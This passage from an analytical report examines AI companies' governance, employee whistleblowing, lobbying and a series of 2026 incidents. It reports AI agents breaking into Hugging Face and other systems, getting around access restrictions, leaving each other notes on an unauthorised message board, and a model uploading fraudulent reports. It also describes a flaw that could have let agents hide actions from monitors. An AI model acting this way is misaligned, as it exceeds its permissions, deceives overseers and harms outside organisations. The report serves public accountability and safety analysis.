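Anthropic says in the filing that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that purpose, even if this lowers the value of their shares in the near term. Directors who delayed a dangerous model could point to this warning if shareholders sued.

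The duty allows directors to put safety first but doesn't require them to. Delaware's courts will generally accept a public benefit corporation's decision if its directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. That standard could protect directors who release a risky model as well as directors who hold one back. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, even if a decision endangers other people. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares.

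Despite Anthropic's unusual structure, OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule in one respect, because they may not consider profits at all when they decide questions of safety. This doesn't necessarily make OpenAI's decisions safer, since directors can persuade themselves that a profitable release also serves the mission.

Public shareholders can't outvote either the founders or the trust, so they could not force Anthropic to release a model. Creditors and business partners may have more influence than voters. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show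 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

If the board stopped the release of new models, the company would still owe most of that money, and it might struggle to raise more if revenue fell. Anthropic could survive a short pause, because it had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from the share sale. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford. Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could pause, but it has dropped that promise.

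Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies often speak differently to investors and the public, but here the difference concerns what shareholders have been led to expect if a long pause becomes necessary.

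Anthropic also warned investors that new models could develop so quickly that the company would not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that this was a governance issue, "not an ordinary technology risk." No share structure solves this problem, because directors can use a veto only if they get the evidence before the decision, and a board that meets every few months may not get it in time.

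### When a parent company or founder has the last word

Google DeepMind's managers can halt their own work, but Google can overrule them. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 and spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, answers to the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its shareholder votes.

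DeepMind has internal councils that review the safety of its models, and an executive who disagreed with them would at least have to hear their objections. Little is publicly known about what the councils have blocked or whether anyone senior has overruled them. Google has had no public dispute like OpenAI's, which could mean that the arrangement works well or that Google settles its disagreements in private.

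At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds about 60% of the shareholder votes. The directors could dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI through SpaceX. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, but this became widely known only when journalists found the records more than a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls his company, and outsiders know even less about who could restrain him.

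One advantage of founder control is that investors could not vote Zuckerberg out for refusing to sell a model he thought was too dangerous. But the structure does little to protect the public unless the founder is careful and has sound judgement. Anyone who trusts Meta or xAI to stop when a model is too dangerous is therefore mostly trusting one man, who may see the danger quite differently from his safety staff.

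### Employees as a check

Employees sometimes learn of a danger before the directors do, and a company can't train a model without its staff. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The dispute shows that staff can make a company give up business, although it was not about catastrophic risk.

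Staff can use the same power to keep a project going, as OpenAI's did when they forced Altman's return. How they are likely to use it depends partly on what they own, since employees with valuable shares may lose a lot of money if a pause lowers the price. Anthropic's listing has made this conflict easier to see, because its staff can now check every day what a delay might cost them. Many employees have pledged shares to charity, but they may still want the charity to receive as much as possible.

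Employees can warn outsiders only if they are free to speak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. They could not disclose that the agreement existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

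Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that Altman had signed and that contained similar powers. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

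Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement clauses, though it attached them to some severance packages rather than to shares people had already earned. A critic publicised the clauses two months after the revelations about OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had recognised that the practice conflicted with its mission and had already begun to remove them. He said that former employees were free to disclose the agreements and raise safety concerns, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this. The long essay against Anthropic disputes that they were unclear, citing former employees who say the agreements plainly prohibited disclosure. Anthropic could settle the point by publishing the old wording.

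Both companies then changed their rules. OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024. The same month, Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses would not prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed. These changes remove an obstacle to speaking out, but both came only after outsiders had exposed the old agreements.

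Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has prohibited large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from catastrophic risk. Employees must have reasonable grounds for the report, and can make it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and regularly update their directors on them.

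SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who comes across a dangerous result may have to depend on general employment law. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper, and it suits specific warnings better than general ones. A researcher who has seen a manager alter a test report can describe a specific danger, but one who thinks the whole company is moving too fast may struggle to.

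### What resignations show

A resignation is better evidence when the person gives something up and makes a claim that others can check. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement is strong evidence that he believed what he said, because few people would risk most of their wealth to exaggerate a complaint. Jan Leike's complaint that his team lacked computing power was specific enough for OpenAI to answer with figures. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not describe a decision that outsiders could investigate.

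A sincere and well-informed person can still be wrong. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely may leave a company that is taking reasonable precautions, because no precautions available to it would satisfy them. Jacob Coxon's judgment of his two former employers deserves attention, but it depends partly on how dangerous he thinks the technology is, and other researchers with similar access disagree.

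Outsiders can also learn little from a few resignations about how common a view is. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If 1% of them thought the company was reckless, that would be about 53 people, and outsiders might hear from only one or two. The others might stay for the money or, like Samuel Marks, because they hope to reduce the danger from inside.

Having few public resignations over safety is weak evidence that a company is careful. A developer that hired hardly any safety researchers has few who could resign, and people who worry about catastrophe may never have applied. Such resignations are therefore a poor way to compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

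Resigning can draw attention to a danger, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next decision, as happened when Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI.

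## What do accidents and the response to them show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases, and in October its public list reached 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Anthropic, Meta and Google together have acknowledged only a handful of break-ins.

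OpenAI has the highest count and may be the most careless of these companies, but the count can't establish that. The number of incidents on public record is the number that happened, multiplied by the share the company found and the share of those it published. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year, finds 90% of them and publishes all of those. Another has 100, finds 10% and publishes half of those. The first would have 18 incidents on record and the second would have five, although five times as many incidents happened at the second.

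Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared hospital wards and reported in 1996 that the better-led nursing teams had more recorded medication errors. She concluded that nurses on those wards were more willing to report their mistakes.

OpenAI's count will probably keep rising because the company is still searching for incidents. It is analysing about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Even a thorough search will miss some. GovAI's Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", Gioino reports.

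Counting incidents is less useful than asking whether each one did harm, whether the company noticed it, how soon the company told the people affected, and what it changed afterwards. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### The break-ins of 2026

The table covers the main cases in which developers' agents entered outside systems without permission.

| Developer and target | Date of event | Date of discovery | Disclosure |
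|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible; OpenAI came forward on 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare portal | June | Unclear | OpenAI told the government in September; Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
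| Meta: an unnamed company | Unclear | Unclear | The Information, a news site, reported it in August; Meta then confirmed it |
| Google: outside systems | May | Unclear | Journalists reported it in September; Google then confirmed it |

Anthropic was the only developer to speak publicly about its own case before anyone else did, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports Albanese's announcement that OpenAI's agents had entered the health portal.

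The biggest gap is information about when companies discovered their incidents. If a company discloses a May incident in September, it may have failed to notice for four months, which would be a failure of competence, or it may have known all along and kept quiet, which would be a failure of honesty. An outsider can't tell which happened without knowing when the company found out.

The causes also differed. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. OpenAI had restricted its agents' access, but the agents found ways around the restrictions. Leaving a test connected is a more basic mistake, but easier to fix. If a developer's own models can get around its restrictions, the problem may get worse as the models improve.

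Meta said that in its case Irregular, an independent testing firm, had made the mistake, and that Meta's model had not escaped from a sandbox (a computer environment isolated from other systems). That is a fair account of who made the error, but Meta chose the tester, supplied the model, and could have required proof that the test was offline.

### How much harm the break-ins did

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Meta's model changed the internal systems of the company it entered, and Meta has not named the company or explained what changed.

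Other cases seem to have done little damage. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used US government websites in ways that went beyond their instructions, but that the Securities and Exchange Commission said they had reached no non-public information and the Department of Education found no sign that its site was affected. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits that readers never saw. The foundation also suspects that the agents' millions of automated queries contributed to an outage in May.

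None of this came close to a catastrophe. But the amount of harm depends partly on luck, because a company that isn't watching its agents doesn't choose which systems they reach. In one of the incidents that OpenAI published in October, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had refused it access. The same lack of supervision could have caused no damage or a great deal, depending on what the website controlled. An outsider judging the developer therefore learns more from what the company saw and did than from how much harm resulted.

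### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents that should have been isolated left each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
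- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and the message board, and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of a software store that the agents used. They took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.
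- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the announced break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The break-in began 46 days after OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet through the software store. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how organisations come to tolerate warning signs. In January 1986, a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, beginning in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but each shuttle had come home safely, so engineers and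 managers decided that some damage was acceptable. They then judged the next damaged seal by the looser standard.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that most of the people involved followed the rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, and did not find that managers had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. An organisation can therefore drift into danger without anyone deciding to be reckless.

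OpenAI's decision of 27 June may have been an example. Staff who connected the alert to a test might have reasoned that agents often misbehave in tests and that this one had so far done no damage. This is a guess, because OpenAI's account gives their advice but not their reasons.

The record better fits another of Vaughan's findings, that dividing work among many teams can keep a warning from reaching the people who need it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen it in May. The leaders repaired what looked like an ordinary security fault and restarted the tests.

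The remedy depends on which explanation is right. OpenAI needs stricter rules about when to stop if staff had grown used to misbehaving agents, and better ways of passing warnings on if the warning never reached the right people. It has announced both. When a serious alert comes in, the staff on duty now have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The day before the Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that the flight was unsafe.

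The monitoring was also incomplete. OpenAI runs AI systems that read its agents' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but before the incident it had used them mainly on its staff's coding tools and less on research. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, since they would have interfered with a test of hacking ability, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only alerts staff.

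### Telling the people affected

OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in but quick to report it. It told Hugging Face on the day it linked the break-in to its models, and told the public the next day. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

At least two months passed between the Medicare incident and the report to the Australian government. At least some of OpenAI's other delays occurred because the company didn't notice the incidents sooner. Financiarul describes four incidents from June that OpenAI published together in October. The company had discovered three of them only in August or September. In one of the incidents, a model had paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than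 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

A precaution prevented OpenAI from notifying the users whose images its agents had posted online. The company had separated the images from users' accounts to protect their privacy, Sözcü reports, and could not match them up again.

On 16 September OpenAI published a policy for disclosing cases of misalignment, together with six reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. The policy was voluntary, but it came after embarrassing press coverage. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, the company admitted after new reports of misbehaving agents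 that it was "past time" to define such standards.

James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial and aviation accidents, explained in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) why internal reporting matters. Serious accidents are rare, so an organisation has to learn from near misses, events that could have done serious harm but didn't. It hears about them only if the staff involved report them. Reason argued that people do so when reporting is easy, when they don't expect punishment for honest mistakes, and when they can see that somebody acts on their reports. He called this a reporting culture.

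Companies face similar incentives. After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general wrote to demand more details and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. A rival that had found a similar incident in its own records might have decided it was safer to say nothing. Reason wanted organizations to distinguish honest errors from recklessness rather than excuse everything. His argument suggests that governments and customers should penalize an AI developer more for hiding an incident than for having one. Otherwise, the public record of incidents will mostly show which companies disclose them.

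### What outsiders have confirmed

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, unpaid by OpenAI, which gave them more than 1,000 unedited records of what the agents had done. They confirmed that the failure of isolation was large, finding that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack.

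Their work did not cover OpenAI's management, the earlier incidents, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The story of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. It is fairly believable, because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes, but OpenAI might have left out worse ones. Hugging Face's evidence supports a different part of the account, since its investigators had separately found the address of one of OpenAI's servers and some of the same stolen passwords. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike validated its key findings, though CrowdStrike was working on OpenAI's behalf.

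There is less outside evidence about the other developers. Outsiders know about their cases mainly from the companies' own statements and from journalists, so they can't check whether staff at Meta or Google missed similar warnings.

The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and be allowed to run the models involved and study their training data. To investigate management, investigators would also need to read staff messages and interview the people on duty on 27 June.

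### The pauses, and what else changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and on 25 July it stopped all training of the research model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, including on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI has said that meeting its new security standards involved "great cost and delays", but outsiders can't judge how great they were without a figure or a comparison of the old and new schedules.

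In August OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. Spreading the work might bring safety into more projects, or it might leave nobody clearly responsible. One of the failures in July was that a warning from one team did not reach another, so OpenAI needs to show who must now receive such warnings.

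In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards. It announced this pause on 25 September, but ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which would mean it began around 20 September.

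During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the internet, which the company says it fixed. On 23 October, OpenAI published these results and announced that training had resumed three weeks earlier, so outsiders could not examine the case for restarting before training resumed.

The day before, METR and Redwood had published the results of a separate pilot review, which found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

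Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside firms and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. There is less evidence of what Google changed.

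All these pauses were short. A short pause can be enough to repair a known fault, depending on what the company has to demonstrate before restarting. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding the compromised software store, and the repair failed within about a day. In September, it tested its repairs by attacking them before it restarted, which is a better procedure even though that pause was also brief.

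### Openness or repeated failure?

Most of the facts that suggest openness and learning concern OpenAI's conduct after it noticed the break-in. It reported quickly, published an unflattering timeline, gave outsiders access and told more than 100 organisations about incidents that some of them might never have discovered. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends the companies' corrections to their early accounts because a dated correction preserves a record of what they knew at the time. In July OpenAI also published near misses that it could have kept private to protect its image, in which a new model tried to get past its restrictions during internal use.

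Most of the evidence of repeated failure comes from the period before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the problems. Staff saw warnings in May, June and July, but the tests continued or soon restarted. Agents got out again in September, after the company had spent weeks strengthening its defences. OpenAI also lists an incident on 6 October, five days after training resumed, when a model assigned to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports. Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's head of product and technology, said that OpenAI had to accept responsibility for preventing and monitoring these risks, and that AI companies were not doing nearly enough to make their systems safe. OpenAI has acknowledged that in some cases its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

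The difficulty of containing AI agents may partly excuse a developer for an accident, but it is a weak defence for a company that chooses to keep building more capable agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. If containment is unreliable, a developer can run fewer tests, run them on computers with no route to the internet, or wait.

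Both readings can be true, because one concerns honesty and the other competence. OpenAI deserves some credit for honesty, with reservations because it was slow to find or disclose some incidents. There is much less evidence that it was competent at containment, at least until the autumn. Google and Meta can't be judged as confidently, because they did not publish the kind of detail that OpenAI did.

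A company's conduct after an incident can show whether it is learning. It should disclose its near misses before journalists find them. It should delay a release or training run when it receives a serious warning, and publish what it had to prove before restarting. Outsiders should be able to confirm the repairs. The same kind of failure should also become rarer, comparing incidents of similar severity and adjusting for how hard the company looks for them.

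The time between an event and its discovery should also shrink. OpenAI appears to have improved on this. It took until 20 July to connect its agents with a break-in that began on 11 July. In September, by its own dates, it started its pause on about the day the model got out.

This last test matters most for catastrophic risk. Hugging Face could change its passwords and rebuild its servers after nine days. If an agent had spent those nine days helping somebody release a biological weapon, or copying itself beyond its developer's reach, a prompt and honest report on the tenth day would have come too late.

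## Does a company's lobbying match its warnings?

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it argued that pausing alone would leave less careful companies to set the pace. A law that bound every developer would remove that problem. A company that believes AI could cause a catastrophe, and that competition keeps it from slowing down, should therefore want such a law, even though the law would restrain that company too. If its lobbyists work to weaken every bill, its leaders either doubt their own warnings or care more about avoiding restrictions.

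Opposition to one bill proves much less. Someone who takes the danger seriously can still think that a bill would give safety staff too much paperwork, or let an official punish a company for political reasons. A company that objects in good faith should be able to say what changes would win its support, and then support the bill if legislators make them, while a company that only wants to avoid regulation will tend to find a new objection.

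### Bills in the states

California's SB 1047 was an early test in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and to drop a proposed new agency. Legislators made many of these changes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

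Anthropic had stated its conditions and softened its position when legislators met them, which is consistent with good faith, but those conditions weakened the bill. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee the risks but not the form they would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic decided to support transparency first and binding limits once the risks were clearer. If that was the real reason, its lobbyists should have asked for stricter rules as the evidence grew.

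| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Sought changes, then called it probably worthwhile | Opposed it |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Criticised its breadth, then supported the final version | Supported the final version |
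| Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months (2026) | Supported it | Opposed it and suggested annual audits |

Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its endorsement, Anthropic said leading developers already followed similar practices, and that without a law they might cut back their safety programmes to compete. That is a good reason to support the law, but it also means the law required little of Anthropic. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI legislation up to June 2026, similarly finds that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the strictest ones failed.

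Amodei now says that Anthropic helped to pass New York's RAISE Act. His claim fits the final law better than the bill the legislature approved in June 2025, which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised as too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final law in December.

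The Massachusetts proposal divided the companies more clearly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Google joined OpenAI in opposing it. OpenAI wrote to legislators in August 2026, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It warned against "fragmented oversight" and recommended yearly outside audits like those in an Illinois bill. The Massachusetts bill required audits three times as often.

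There is little evidence on the other developers. In 2023 Mistral lobbied, with support from the French government, to keep strict duties for general-purpose models out of the European Union's AI Act. The Chinese developers mostly make any requests of their own government in private.

### Overriding the states, and paying for elections

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A developer may reasonably prefer one set of rules to 50. But if Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them with anything as strong, the developer has fewer rules to follow.

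The ten-year freeze on state AI regulation proposed in 2025, which Congress rejected, offered almost nothing in exchange. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued against it in The New York Times and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency, argues against Trump bill's decade-long state regulatory freeze*.

A later proposal offered more in return for limiting state regulation. In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).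 Trahan and Obernolte followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act.

OpenAI published its own federal proposal that June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI specified preemption far more fully than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. Some vagueness was unavoidable because nobody has settled how to measure these risks, but OpenAI was still more precise about the provision that would free it from state laws than about those that would constrain it.

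The companies and their leaders also spent money on the 2026 elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour light national rules. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gives in his own name, so his donations are better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's policy. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta put $65 million into political groups and then withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

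*Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The total doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for, and some of Anthropic's lobbying was ordinary business. In California, for example, it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour building data centres. Draft legislation is better evidence because it contains the actual requests.

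### The bill Anthropic drafted

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing a draft federal bill to congressional offices. Anthropic described the bill as a version of the proposals in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June. The bill differs from those proposals in several ways.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that could justify blocking a model | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed these up | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
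| How bad the risk must be | A "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| State laws | Override them only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Override some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Evaluators | Explore licensing, and stop developers from shopping for a lenient one | Evaluators must register with the Commerce Department, and developers may pay them |

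Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that no other federal department could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused damage on the scale of the bill's threshold. A judge could act before such damage occurred, but only if the department could show that it was imminent. The Hugging Face break-in was a serious warning about control, but it would have been hard to show that a billion-dollar disaster was imminent.

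Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions from people who had read the bill. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode thinks it would protect the public less than existing law does. States would lose powers to halt a dangerous model, and the federal government would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to weigh the harm to the developer. Bores points out that Anthropic's own June standard rules out overriding any state law with a bill this weak.

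Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had proposed. He thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, but weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules. He was surprised that it did not require evaluators to be licensed, because unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

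Bullock also suggested a good-faith reason for the limits on federal power: a president could abuse that power against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for that fear. The defence department had designated it a supply chain risk, and in June the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. That fear is a reason to make officials go through a court, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would stop California from acting.

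Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. He said the damage threshold came from California law, and that Anthropic had responded to the summer's incidents by adding a provision that would let a court halt a model's internal use. He promised to revise the section on state laws and was working on ways to prevent evaluator shopping. Mowshowitz called the internal-use provision a big improvement, but argued that a bill handed to legislators is an opening request and that Anthropic had started with a compromise.

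In September, Amodei warned that a group of AI agents might take control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. A month later, his lobbyists were circulating a bill weaker in important respects than the one he had outlined in June. Given his own explanation of why Anthropic had held back in 2024, they should have been asking for more.

### The appeals of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked for evaluators working inside AI companies, joint control by governments and industry over the pace of development, and cooperation with China on safety while the US kept its limits on chip exports. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days earlier. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's essay.

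Altman's position has changed more than once. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. By late September 2026 he and Amodei were saying that models needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to the Associated Press. Break-ins by OpenAI's agents that summer or public hostility could explain the latest change.

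A company also risked fairly little by asking for a federal law that autumn, because President Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" and Congress had never passed a federal AI law. Supporting a state bill that had a real chance of passing was a harder test, and OpenAI had opposed one in Massachusetts a few weeks before it called for national rules.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei went further than the October draft. WPXI reports that he wanted authorities to block models that reached certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He said he would make lobbying for such laws a priority. Readers should be able to tell from Anthropic's next draft bill whether he has done so.

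### Senator Warren's question

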